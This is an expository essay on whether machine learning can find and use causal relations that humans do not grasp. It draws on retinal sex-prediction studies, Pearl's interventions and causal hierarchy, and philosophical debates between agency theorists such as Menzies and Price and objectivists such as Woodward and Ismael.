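# Whether artificial intelligence can find and use causal relations that humans do not grasp

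## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Causality is the relation between causes and their effects, such as smoking and lung cancer. People use causal knowledge to explain what has happened and to decide what to do, and much of science is a search for it. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn rules from examples. These programs sometimes find regularities that no specialist had noticed or can explain. Whether they could also find and use causes that people do not understand is a question for philosophy as much as for computer science, because the answer depends on what a cause is and how much a program can learn about causes from data.

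### A case from eye medicine

A fundus photograph is a picture of the retina. Eye doctors have examined retinas since the mid-nineteenth century without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model to do this on 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model achieved an AUROC of 0.93 on later photographs not used in training. AUROC is the chance that the model, given one photograph of each sex, ranks the two correctly, so guessing would give 0.5. Poplin and colleagues had reached 0.97 in 2018 with about ten times as many photographs. Korot's team wrote that clinicians knew of no distinct features that separate the sexes.

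The model was less accurate on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital (78.6%) than on the Biobank photographs (86.5%). Many of the Moorfields patients had disease at the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Accuracy was 69.4% for those patients and 85.4% for the rest.

Five years on, the puzzle is only partly solved. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, write that the features behind such predictions "remain elusive". Their own method combines 42 measurements of each photograph, such as the angles of blood vessels and the colour around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. It reaches 80.4% accuracy in people over 40. They compare this with 97% for deep learning, but that figure is Poplin's AUROC, not an accuracy, so it is hard to tell how large the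 gap is. They also hypothesise that sex hormones may shape the retina, because their method does better on children who have reached the age of puberty than on younger ones.

The model assigns labels to photographs, so none of this is a causal discovery yet. Sex presumably affects the retina by some route that nobody has traced, but altering a man's retinal vessels would not change his sex.

### Four questions in one

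Whether machines can find and use causal relations that humans do not grasp depends on several questions. One is whether causal relations exist independently of human minds. Most people would say that the moon's gravity moved the tides long before anyone watched them. Some philosophers tie the concept of cause to the standpoint of a being that can act (the agency theory), while interventionists take causal relations to be objective facts about what would happen if certain things were changed. If causation belonged only to the human standpoint, it would be doubtful that there could be a cause no human could grasp.

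A causal claim connects variables, meaning features that can take different values. Somebody has to choose these variables, and the choice may depend on who makes it. An ophthalmologist picks optic discs, arteries and veins. Korot's model took a grid of pixels as input, and what it computes from them need not match any structure described in an anatomy textbook. Variables can also differ in their level of detail. A physicist, for example, may describe a gas by its temperature or by the motions of its molecules. A machine that used different variables from ours might find relations that we miss with ours, and we can reasonably ask whether those relations would be as real as the ones we know.

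Whether a machine can track causal relations that no person grasps is largely a question of evidence. A high score on photographs the model was not trained on shows only that it has found a predictive pattern, which need not be causal. Stronger evidence would be correct predictions of what happens after someone changes the system, in a case where no person can explain the result.

The remaining question, a practical one, is whether people can govern actions that rest on such relations. The answer matters little when a model identifies a patient's sex from a retinal image, since a doctor can ask the patient. But when a model recommends drug doses, the doctor has to decide whether to follow advice whose reasons she cannot check. She faces this decision even if the pattern behind the advice turns out not to be causal.

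Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. For example, a philosopher may believe that causes exist independently of all minds but doubt that any machine has found one unaided. A regulator may accept that machines find causes nobody understands and still think it possible to supervise those machines by checking their results.

### Correlation, intervention and causal models

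Two variables correlate when knowing the value of one helps predict the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a barometer's reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both. Air pressure is a confounder here, a common cause that can make two variables vary together even when neither affects the other. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

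Pushing the barometer's needle is an intervention, which sets one variable directly and cuts it off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as *do*(X = x). If X is the reading and Y is a storm, the probability of a storm given an observed low reading, P(Y | X = low), is higher than the overall probability of a storm, P(Y). But pushing the needle to low doesn't change the chance of a storm, so P(Y | *do*(X = low)) equals P(Y). A relation between two variables can then be defined as causal if changing one by intervention would change the other or its probability.

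Not every deliberate act counts as an intervention. If an experimenter watches the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match, the needle still correlates with storms but does not cause them. If a drug is inert but the experience of receiving it helps patients recover, patients who get the drug do better, but not because of the drug. The philosopher James Woodward therefore requires that an intervention on X with respect to Y be the only thing that fixes X, affect Y, if at all, only through X, not share a cause with Y in the way that the needle's setting and storms share air pressure, and leave the other causes of Y unchanged. None of these conditions requires a human to act, so a natural event with the right causal history can meet them. Scientists call this a natural experiment.

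A causal model is a graph of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, plus a rule for each variable:

X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)

Pa_i stands for the direct causes of X_i in the graph, and U_i for everything the graph leaves out. Each rule represents a separate mechanism, which one can in principle disrupt without affecting the others. To work out the effect of an intervention, one replaces the rule for X_i with X_i = x and leaves the other rules unchanged. This removes every arrow into X_i from the graph.

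### A treatment that looks harmful

Observing and intervening can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 patients, half have a severe form of an illness and half have a mild form. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Severe, treated | Severe, untreated | Mild, treated | Mild, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
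| Recoveries | 200 | 30 | 90 | 280 |
| Recovery rate | 50% | 30% | 90% | 70% |

Severe cases recover more often with the treatment than without it (50% against 30%), and so do mild cases (90% against 70%). But when the two groups are combined, 290 of the 500 treated patients recover (58%), against 310 of the 500 untreated patients (62%), so the treatment seems to do slight harm. This happens because severity is a confounder. It makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely, so the treated group starts out much sicker.

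To find the effect of the treatment itself, one asks what would happen if doctors treated everybody, and then what would happen if they treated nobody. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for a case of this shape, where Z is the confounder:

P(Y | *do*(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

It weights the recovery rate at each level of severity by how common that level is among all patients. Treating everybody gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. Treating nobody gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%. The treatment therefore raises recovery by 20 percentage points. The raw figures use the same four rates but weight them by the mix of patients within each group, which gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% for the treated and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62% for the untreated.

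The right weights depend on the causal model, which the table does not contain. If doctors had chosen whom to treat by tossing a coin, and "severe" described a patient's condition a week later, the same numbers would mean that treatment raised the share of patients in a severe condition from 20% to 80%. With no confounder to correct for, the comparison of 58% with 62% would show the true effect, and the treatment would do harm on balance. Pearl points out that when a graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, as this one does, no data on those variables can confirm or refute it, so the estimate is only as good as the assumptions behind it. When some pairs have no arrow between them, data can narrow the choice of graph to some extent.

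### What training for prediction delivers

Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas with adjustable numbers called weights, often tens of millions of them. Developers feed the network an example, compare its output with the correct label, and compute a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process many times over the whole set of examples. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained a network this way to tell the sex of patients with diabetic eye disease. They used 2,071 photographs for training, 448 for choosing settings and another 448 for the final test. They also matched the men and women for age, ethnicity,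 disease severity and blood sugar, because if the women had been older, for example, the network could have scored well by estimating age, a shortcut that would fail on other patients.

Now let the input be whether a patient got the treatment, and the label whether the patient recovered. Delavari's team used a loss called binary cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network outputs a recovery probability *q* for treated patients, its average loss on them is

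−0.58 log *q* − 0.42 log(1 − *q*)

and this is smallest at *q* = 0.58. For untreated patients the best output is 0.62 by the same reasoning. Training pushes the network towards exactly these numbers, and as predictions they are correct. An insurer who knew only which patients had received the treatment, and wanted to estimate how many of each group had recovered, could not do better. A hospital that used the same numbers to decide whether to offer the treatment would drop something that works.

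Data from more patients would not help, because it would only make the estimates of 58% and 62% more precise. If severity were added to the inputs, the network would learn the four separate rates, which give the right advice for each patient if severity comes before treatment. In the coin-toss version, the network would learn the same four rates, but they would make a harmful treatment look good.

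### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The first, seeing, concerns P(y | x), how an observation should change one's expectations, as when a symptom points to a disease. The second, doing, concerns P(y | *do*(x)), the effect of an action, such as whether taking this aspirin will cure my headache. The third, imagining, concerns counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in a given case had something been different, as when I ask whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Pearl writes the probability of such a claim as P(y_x | x′, y′), the chance that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. According to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), each level contains the one below it, and questions at a higher level cannot in general be reduced to a lower one.

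In the treatment example, 58% belongs to seeing and 70% to doing. An imagining question is whether a severe patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it. Even a perfect randomised trial could not settle this. It would show that 50% of severe patients recover with treatment and 30% without. If the treatment never hurts anyone, 30% recover in either case and another 20% only if treated, so 60% of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered anyway. But it is also possible that 50% recover only if treated and a different 30% only if untreated, in which case none of the treated patients who recovered would have done so anyway. Both populations would produce the same trial results. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that an exact answer for an individual requires a fully specified causal model, but that researchers can still calculate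 limits without one. In this example, the limits are 0% and 60%.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places learning from labelled or unlabelled data at the level of seeing. It places multi-armed bandits, which are programs that repeatedly choose among actions and learn from the payoffs, at the level of doing. In 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes. Only tests of later machines can settle how much of that claim still holds. He is still correct on the logical point that passive observations alone, however many, do not determine the effects of interventions.

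### What it means that nobody grasps something

A system is opaque when people cannot follow why it gives the output it does. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) observe in *Explainable AI* that AI now outperforms people in several scientific and engineering tasks, while its internal representations often remain opaque. Opacity in a model is easy to confuse with obscurity in the thing modelled. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease are opaque, although ophthalmologists know the small haemorrhages and fatty deposits that mark the disease. Yamashita's regression can be inspected, and it shows that women's optic discs are on average more oval and that their vessels run closer to the fovea, but the reason for these differences is obscure. When a neural network tells sex from a retina, the network is opaque and the thing it models is also obscure. Heat maps, a common tool for explaining such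 networks, mark the regions of a photograph that most influenced the output, but Delavari and colleagues caution that they do not show which feature in a region mattered.

"Nobody grasps it" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody understands a thing so far, or that nobody could, however much explanation and time they had. Korot and colleagues lean towards the stronger reading when they write that a network's integration of countless pixel-level variations is "impossible for humans to match". In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn from a network. They used a trained network to help identify differences between men's and women's retinas, such as a darker zone around the optic disc in men, and taught these to 26 ophthalmologists in a session of about 15 minutes. Before the session,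 the ophthalmologists picked the man's retina from a pair 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. Afterwards they were right 65.9% of the time, and 31 people with no medical experience of retinas did equally well. AUROC also scores the ranking of pairs, so these results are comparable with the network's own scores of 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of test photographs. Both groups came close to the network's performance but remained far below Poplin's 0.97.

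Part of what the networks pick up was therefore never beyond human grasp. The experiment does not show whether people could grasp the rest. In Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, one of the experiment's authors, took the remaining errors as a sign that more differences await discovery. That may be so, but the remaining differences could also be too slight or too scattered for a person to use. Failure to explain something is weak evidence that nobody could. For example, professionals once needed years to learn to tell the sex of day-old chicks. Delavari and colleagues recount that researchers then identified a simple distinguishing feature, and novices who had it explained to them soon performed as well as the professionals.

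Recognising a feature falls short of grasping a cause. The ophthalmologists learned that the zone around the disc tends to be darker in men, but not what makes it darker. The network they got the clue from could classify the photographs without that information.

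## Philosophical arguments on whether causation depends on agents

A machine can find a cause that people have missed only if that cause exists whether or not people know about it. Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about whether causes exist independently of the beings who think about them and act on them.

### From Hume's habit to Cartwright's strategies

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that our idea of necessary connection, the idea that a cause makes its effect happen, comes from habit. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first ball roll, the contact, and the second ball roll away, but we see nothing that compels the second ball to move. After we have seen enough collisions, the sight of the first ball approaching makes us expect the second to move. *Causal Interactionism* (Van Aken, 2018) quotes Hume's definition of cause,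 in which the idea of one object "determines the mind to form the idea of the other".

A network trained for prediction behaves much like Hume's observer, since after many examples it reliably produces a certain output for a given input. Low barometer readings precede storms as regularly as low air pressure does, so neither the network nor the observer could tell from habit alone which was the cause. A machine might well form habits that we lack. On Hume's account, it would then have found regularities that we had missed but, like us, would not have perceived any necessity in nature.

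Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the notion of cause. In "On the Notion of Cause" (1913) he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age, surviving, like the monarchy", only because people wrongly suppose it harmless. The philosopher Jenann Ismael explains his reasoning in *Causation in a Physical World*. Newton's laws are equations that relate the state of a system at one time to its state at other times. An astronomer can use the current positions and velocities of the sun, moon and planets to calculate both past and future eclipses. Since the state at any time determines the states before and after it, nothing in the equations corresponds to one event producing another. If Russell was right, a machine that surpassed every physicist would give us better equations, but there would be no causes for it to discover. By 1927 Russell had changed his mind and described the aim of physics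 as discovering the "causal skeleton of the world".

Nancy Cartwright answered Russell in "Causal Laws and Effective Strategies" (1979). She accepted his account of the laws of physics but argued that we need causes to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. In Ismael's example, smoking causes both bad breath and cancer. People with bad breath therefore get cancer more often, perhaps even as a matter of physical law, but treating bad breath does not prevent cancer.

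The laws alone do not reveal this difference. They determine which whole histories of the world are possible. But an intervention cuts a variable off from its past causes, and this never strictly happens in any of those histories. According to Ismael, scientists get the missing information by isolating parts of the world in a laboratory, randomising what goes into them and watching what comes out.

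Cartwright's argument applies to any being with goals. A machine whose task was to prevent cancer would also have to treat smoking and bad breath differently, however it represented the two. But her argument does not settle what makes a strategy effective. Causal relations may exist in the world and agents exploit them, or "cause" may just be our name for whatever agents can exploit.

### Causation as a secondary quality

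Several philosophers have held that causation is tied to what agents can exploit. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright argued in 1971 that when we call one event the cause of another, we mean that we could bring about the second if we could produce the first. The eruption of Vesuvius was a problem for this view because it destroyed Pompeii, yet nobody can make a volcano erupt. In a passage Woodward quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Wright responded by dividing the disaster into smaller events with causes that people can manipulate, such as a falling stone killing a man or a roof collapsing under a load.

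Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave the agency theory its fullest form in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). Philosophers call colour a secondary quality because its nature involves how things look to observers. On one common theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions. Menzies and Price proposed that causation relates to our experience of acting as colour relates to our experience of seeing. On their definition, A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

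Menzies and Price spelled this out using what they called agent probabilities. P_A(B) is the probability that B would have if an agent freely chose to bring about A. A causes B if P_A(B) is greater than P(B), and the correlation between them is spurious if the two probabilities are equal. Pushing down the barometer's needle doesn't change the chance of a storm, so by this test the needle's fall doesn't cause the storm. P_A(B) works much like Pearl's P(B | *do*(A)), except that Menzies and Price explain it through free choice, and Pearl explains his through the removal of arrows from a graph.

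Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, revisits four objections that he and Menzies had tried to answer. One was that agency theories confuse how we find out about causes with what causes are. Critics said that experiments are excellent evidence for causal claims, but that this does not make experimenting part of causation. Menzies and Price replied that a secondary quality is by its nature a relation to our responses. Looking red is how we find out that a tomato is red, and on this view it is also what being red consists in.

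Critics also called the definition circular, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. Menzies and Price answered that a child can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without any earlier concept of colour. They argued that we learn what bringing about is in a similar way, by doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Price now prefers to give up the definition and explain instead why creatures like us came to talk of causes at all, a project he calls philosophical anthropology. On this account, our ancestors had to be agents to acquire the concept of causation, but they did not need to think of themselves as agents, so the explanation is not circular.

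The hardest objection concerned causes that nobody can manipulate. Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, and no one can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price replied that seismologists can simulate the movement of plates, and that the real plates resemble such a simulation in certain intrinsic features that are not themselves causal. Woodward objected that small models often fail to scale up, because processes they leave out become important at the size of a continent. A model is a good guide only if the same causal processes operate in the model and in the real plates, so the resemblance has to be causal after all.

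Price replies that Woodward also believes in causes inside the sun and in distant galaxies, so he too needs some principle for extending the concept to places no one can reach. Woodward does need one, but for a different purpose. He does not try to define causation in non-causal terms, so he can appeal to sameness of causal process. Menzies and Price attempted such a definition in 1993, and Woodward's objection defeats it. Price's later version avoids the objection, but only because it is no longer an account of what causation is.

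The last objection was that an agency theory makes causes depend on people, so there could have been none before people existed. Menzies and Price again appealed to colour. Although the concept of red involves human beings, sunsets were red before anything could see them, because we apply the standards we actually have when we call them red. In the same way, an asteroid caused the extinction of the dinosaurs although no human agent was there.

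Menzies and Price (1993) expected agents with very different powers to recognise the same range of causal relations, since each could reason by analogy from what it can do to what it cannot. A machine with better instruments would then agree with us about what causes what, though it could use more of those causes. Menzies and Price made an exception only for beings that think but cannot act, like the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined. Such beings would have no concept of cause. A program that only receives data seems to be in the same position.

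*Perspektivistická genealogie kauzality*, a Czech article on causal perspectivalism, argues the opposite, that the distinction between cause and effect can matter to creatures that only observe. This is plausible, because a tree that could observe but not act would predict storms better if it knew to ignore the barometer whenever a child had been playing with the needle. The tree would need some grasp of what interventions do, but it would not have to perform any.

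### Woodward's case for causes without agents

Woodward agrees that people formed the concept of cause because they could manipulate things. But in a passage from *Making Things Happen* (2003) that Price quotes, he insists that a relation which supports manipulation would still hold "even if we did not exist at all". Otherwise our ability to change X would somehow create the connection between X and Y, which he regards as magical thinking. He also questions how a purely human distinction could have been useful to us, since if nature contained only correlations, animals would gain nothing from the effort of sorting them into causal and non-causal ones.

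His definition of an intervention, given in the previous section, does not mention humans. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he shows why this matters with the example of the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms to exist, let alone agents. It is hard to know what to imagine when asked what would have happened if humans had changed something there. An interventionist need only ask what would have followed if a variable had taken another value in a way that meets the definition's conditions.

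Interventionists grant that somebody has to choose the variables. Ismael explains that whether one variable causes another is a well-defined question only once someone has specified the variables and the background conditions, and that it is then a question of fact.

Woodward illustrates what such a fact amounts to with two sets of equations that fit the same data. Suppose that X is the amount of fertiliser on a field, Y the leaf area of the crop and Z its yield, while U and V stand for everything else:

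Y = 2X + U

Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

If we keep the equation for Y and replace the old equation for Z with this one, the solutions stay the same, and so do the observed correlations among fertiliser, leaf area and yield. But the two systems make conflicting causal claims, since removing one unit of leaf lowers the yield by 3 in the original system and has no effect on it in the new one. If insects stripped leaves from some fields, for reasons unconnected with anything else that affects the harvest, the yields would fit only one of the systems, whether or not any farmer looked.

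Woodward admits one small element of subjectivity. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we do not blame a stranger in a distant city, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought the drugs. This is because we do not regard the stranger's visit as a serious possibility, and which possibilities we regard as serious depends partly on our interests and beliefs.

Another worry is that interventionism is circular, because it defines causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Woodward thinks this circularity is harmless. To find out whether leaf area affects yield, we need to know that the insects do not affect yield by some other route, but we do not need to know already whether leaf area affects it. In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) argues that the circularity is vicious, so interventionism cannot explain what causation is, though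 part of it survives as an account of how we learn about causes by intervening. If he is right, objectivists lack a definition of causation, but causation could still exist independently of us, as do many other things that we cannot define in simpler terms.

If Woodward is right, capable machines would change how much anyone knows about causal relations, but not the relations themselves. A machine that used its own variables would be dealing with facts as objective as those about fertiliser and yield. Whether it understood them is a separate question. Woodward distinguishes three kinds of agent. The first learns only what follows from its own actions. The second recognises the same relationship when other agents act. The third, which has what he calls a fully causal viewpoint, also recognises it in nature, where no agent is acting. A multi-armed bandit program, which learns the payoffs of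 its own choices, need not be more than the first kind.

### Price's agents who remember the future

Price later decided that he and Menzies had been wrong to expect all agents to agree. His argument in "Causal Perspectivalism" (2007) begins with what deliberation requires. A gardener deciding whether to water a plant regards the watering as directly up to her and the plant's survival as something she can achieve by watering. She holds everything else fixed, including whatever she already knows or could find out before she decides, such as yesterday's weather. She has to, because nobody can coherently treat the same thing both as information for a decision and as something the decision will settle.

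We hold the past fixed because we have memories and records of it and none of the future. Physicists and philosophers have traced this difference to entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which rises with time in our part of the universe. Price takes seriously the possibility that entropy falls with time in some distant region. Intelligent creatures there would remember what we call the future and make plans about what we call the past. Looking at our gardener, they would hold the plant's survival fixed and ask what they could use it to bring about. When we say that A causes B, they would say that B causes A, as Ismael (2015) puts it in *How do causes depend on us?* Price sees no reason to think their perspective is less valid than ours.

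He compares "cause" with "foreigner". People on each side of a border correctly call those on the other side foreigners. Foreigners do not vanish when we stop thinking about them, and we can discover facts about them. But a traveller who notices that foreigners call her a foreigner has learnt that the distinction is less objective than she thought.

The comparison also lets Price answer Woodward's question about what purpose the distinction serves. Words such as "here" and "now" describe nothing that could be seen from outside space and time, but a person with a map still needs to know where she is on it. A concept may be indispensable to creatures in a certain situation because it fits that situation.

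Price then argues that the charge of magical thinking applies to the objectivist instead. Suppose that two wormholes connect us with a remote region, and that two matched clocks, one sent through each, run in opposite directions in time when they arrive. Our answer to what causes what in that region would depend on which wormhole we imagined entering by. An objectivist who picks one answer as the true one has no evidence for it, and if she decides by imagining an agent there, she is using the same method as Price. He concludes that the objectivist is the one who forgets that we are not gods, because she gives our own viewpoint a god-like authority.

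Price's template makes causation depend on agents, but it doesn't require them to be human. Machines built on Earth, like us, store records of the past and not of the future, so he should expect them to agree with us about the direction of causation. They may differ from us in what they can know before they act and in what they can control. Price treats Woodward's stranger with the antibiotics as an everyday example of such variation, because we treat the behaviour of distant strangers as fixed. For a dispatch system that could send any courier in the country to the patient's door, the visit would be one of the options. If the system judged that the courier's absence caused the death, it would be no more mistaken than we are when we don't count that absence as a cause.

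### What the reversed agents establish

The relation that creatures with reversed memories call "cause" may not be causation, even if such creatures are possible. Ismael draws a comparison with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where a different chemical, XYZ, looks and tastes like water and plays the same part in people's lives. Most philosophers concluded that XYZ is not water, even if the inhabitants call it "water". Price's example fits two readings of "cause". The word might mean whatever plays a certain role in deliberation for the creature concerned, in which case what it applies to varies from creature to creature, as with "foreigner". Or, like "water", it might mean whatever plays that role for us, in which case the reversed creatures are talking about something else.

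Ismael prefers to say that causation depends on us pragmatically. The conditions under which a causal claim is true make no explicit reference to agents. But the physical world contains many other equally real relations, and facts about us explain why causation matters so much in our lives.

In her overview chapter she describes the physics behind the direction of causation, following the philosopher David Albert. He combines Newton's laws, a probability distribution over the detailed states a system might be in, and the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. If we hold fixed everything anyone could observe or look up about the present large-scale state of the world and make a small local change, the change alters the probabilities of later events but leaves the large-scale past as it was. Agents like us can therefore affect the future but not the past, even though Newton's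 laws have no preferred direction in time.

Ismael says that causes are "partly inside, partly outside" the head. In this account, the world contains pathways along which a change in one place makes a difference elsewhere, whether or not anybody uses them. The pathways have no built-in direction and do not compel anything to happen. Agents who gather information about the past and act on the future divide them into causes and effects.

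This answers much of Price's challenge to the objectivist. The low entropy of the early universe does not depend on anyone's viewpoint, so an objectivist can say that causal direction is objective relative to the local direction in which entropy increases, just as "downhill" is objective relative to local gravity. She must give up the idea that every pair of connected events has its own direction, and she should admit that the question of causal direction has no single answer in the wormhole case. *Perspectivism with objectivity, causal and temporal* offers her a further defence by separating perspectives from the subjects who can adopt them, in the way that there is a view from a mountain top even when nobody has climbed it.

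Perspectivalism survives Woodward's main objection too, though in a weaker form than its name suggests. Price never claimed that our abilities create the connection between smoking and cancer. The reversed creatures disagree with us about which end of the connection to call the cause, but they have no reason to think that bad breath and cancer are connected except through smoking. The direction of causation and the choice of what to hold fixed depend on the agent. Van Aken likewise finds more agreement between Price and Woodward than either admits, and argues that both make causation objective in a relative but not an absolute sense.

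Of the three positions, Ismael's most readily allows for causes that humans do not grasp. If the world contains many equally real relations and our needs explain why we attend to one of them, then agents with other needs might attend to others. They might also divide a system more finely or coarsely than we do. Whether we should call these relations "causes" would depend partly on what we mean by the word, as with Putnam's XYZ, but the relations would exist either way.

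### Causes as explanations within a discipline

Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, reject the idea that causation is one thing, which computer scientists who extract causal graphs from data usually assume. They use the method of ordinary language philosophy, which is to look at how people use a word. They find that physicists, ecologists and economists mean different things by "cause", but that in every field a causal claim describes the central mechanisms by which an outside influence or an internal process changes the course of a system.

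Their criticism of causal machine learning is partly technical. A causal graph implies that certain variables will be unrelated once others are held constant, and researchers can test each of these implications. The team could not find a paper in which a graph learned from real data passed all of these tests. The methods also commonly assume that the data include every common cause of the variables studied, which is rarely true in medicine or the social sciences. Kungurtsev and colleagues still consider the methods useful as statistics, but they object to treating the results as established causal relations.

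They think that mathematical models can describe causes completely only in physics and engineering. Biological systems are open to their surroundings and work at several scales at once, so biologists need consistent evidence from different levels, and social scientists need even more support from neighbouring fields. This advice is sensible, but Russell's argument makes it odd to privilege physics, because the equations of physics may describe a system completely without marking anything in it as a cause.

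The team also holds that for a statistical model to count as causal, someone in the relevant field should understand it as describing cause and effect. Taken strictly, this would rule out a machine's claim to have found a causal relation, at least until a specialist understood that relation. Non-human agents could make such claims on their own behalf only if they had something like a discipline, with shared standards for explaining mechanisms.

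The requirement is a reasonable rule for when scientists should announce a cause, but it is much less convincing as an account of what causes are. Ships' surgeons prevented scurvy with citrus fruit long before chemists identified vitamin C, even though they had no correct account of the mechanism and some of their theories about it were wrong. By Cartwright's standard they had an effective strategy, and so had found a cause.

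## A physical model of a non-human agent, and the choice of variables

Critics of agency theories say that if causes depend on agents, causes would have been different had human beings been different. Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, explore this objection by describing a non-human agent that obeys the known laws of physics. The agent consists of an actuator, a sensor and a learning machine. The actuator does work on the world, as a motor does, and the world does work on the sensor, as sound does on a microphone. The learning machine, which sits between them, receives a copy of each action, predicts what the sensor will register, compares the prediction with the actual reading and adjusts its settings to reduce the error.

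All three parts need a power supply and give off heat, so they increase the entropy of their surroundings. Evans and his co-authors argue that this is why the agent can act only towards the future and learn only about the past. In their model, a device without a human mind is therefore in the temporal situation that Price describes.

### Particles and a hill

The same three researchers work through a simple example in *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* (2023). A source fires particles one at a time at a small hill. Slow particles cannot climb the hill, so they return to the source. Fast particles go over the top, where an absorber captures them, and the source loses their energy. At first the source fires fast and slow particles with equal probability. The agent records a 1 for each fast particle it fires and a 0 for each slow one. Its sensor records a 1 when a particle returns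 and a 0 when none does. The sensor record is therefore always the opposite of the action record, a relation that logicians call NOT.

Let *p* be the chance that the next particle is fast. A feedback circuit leaves *p* alone when a particle returns and multiplies it by 1 − λ when one is lost, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the feedback. After N losses, *p* has fallen from ½ to ½(1 − λ)^N. If λ is small, this is close to

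½ · exp(−λN)

With λ = 0.1 and N = 20, the formula gives about 7% (the exact value is 6%). Learning slows as the agent improves, because it adjusts *p* only after a loss and losses become rare. The first 20 losses take about 130 shots on average, and the next 20 take more than 1,000.

So far the agent has a good habit and little else. A low value of *p* keeps it from firing fast particles, but does not tell it what would happen to one. The researchers therefore add a learning machine that predicts the sensor reading from the action. The simplest version is a single artificial neuron with two settings, a weight *w* and a bias *b*. If *x* is +1 for a fast particle and −1 for a slow one, the neuron gives the probability of a return as

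1 / (1 + exp(−(*wx* + *b*)))

leaving out a constant for scale. With *w* = −3 and *b* = 0, this is about 5% for fast particles and 95% for slow ones. If the hill were high enough to send everything back, training would instead bring *w* close to 0 and make *b* positive. If it were too low to stop anything, *b* would become negative.

Evans and colleagues conclude that causal relations "just are" the internal settings of the learning machine, and that agents with the same hardware in the same environment share their causal relations. Each agent fires its own random sequence of particles, and noise keeps its settings moving slightly, but the settings of all such agents end up in the same region. The researchers regard this agreement as a kind of objectivity that requires agents, though none of them has to be human.

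### Different hardware

Evans and colleagues write that agents with very different hardware might arrive at "a completely different model" of the same physical system. They imagine an agent whose only actuator is a light source and whose only sensor is a light detector. It would learn how light behaves but could detect nothing else. Scientific instruments extend what we can detect and change, but Evans and colleagues think instruments never free us from our own perspective, because we have to be able to operate them and read their output.

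Computer scientists have come to similar views. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent separates the variables in its causal model from outside influences in its own way. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) counts even a pollution sensor, or the resolution at which someone studies a phenomenon, as a "subject" with its own causal model. On this account it makes no sense to ask for the one true causal description of a system, though the paper denies that this is relativism.

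A "completely different model" could be one that covers other things or one that contradicts ours. The model of the agent that works with light only covers other things. Two machines can also have opposite settings without contradicting each other. Suppose a second machine at the hill has its detector on the far side instead of at the source. This detector records a 1 when a particle comes over, so the machine learns that fast particles give a 1 and slow ones a 0. Its weight settles near +3, while the original machine's settled near −3, but both machines predict the same behavior for any particle. *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* treats the two functions as the same physical process under different labels.

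### Confusing the model with what it models

It is hard to accept that causal relations are the settings of a machine, because the two detectors have opposite settings even though there is one hill and one way in which a particle's speed affects where it goes. Machines in different physical situations can also have the same settings. A machine that faced an electric field instead of a hill could end up with the original machine's settings if the field turned back slow particles and let fast ones through.

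A machine can also be wrong. Suppose someone raises the hill overnight, so that fast particles now come back as well. The machine still gives a fast particle a 5% chance of returning, because its settings match the old relation between speed and return. Learning consists of correcting the settings whenever the sensor reading differs from the prediction, so it depends on such errors.

Evans and his co-authors could reply that they use "causal relation" only for what agents project onto the world, and that agents exploit something else, which the world supplies. They do adopt Ismael's picture of a structure that exists independently of agents. But they also write that the learned relations "do not in fact describe anything in the world". In their later paper, the learning machine comes to replicate the behaviour of its surroundings in a simpler device. That is hard to reconcile with the quoted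 claim, because a replica describes what it replicates, whether well or badly.

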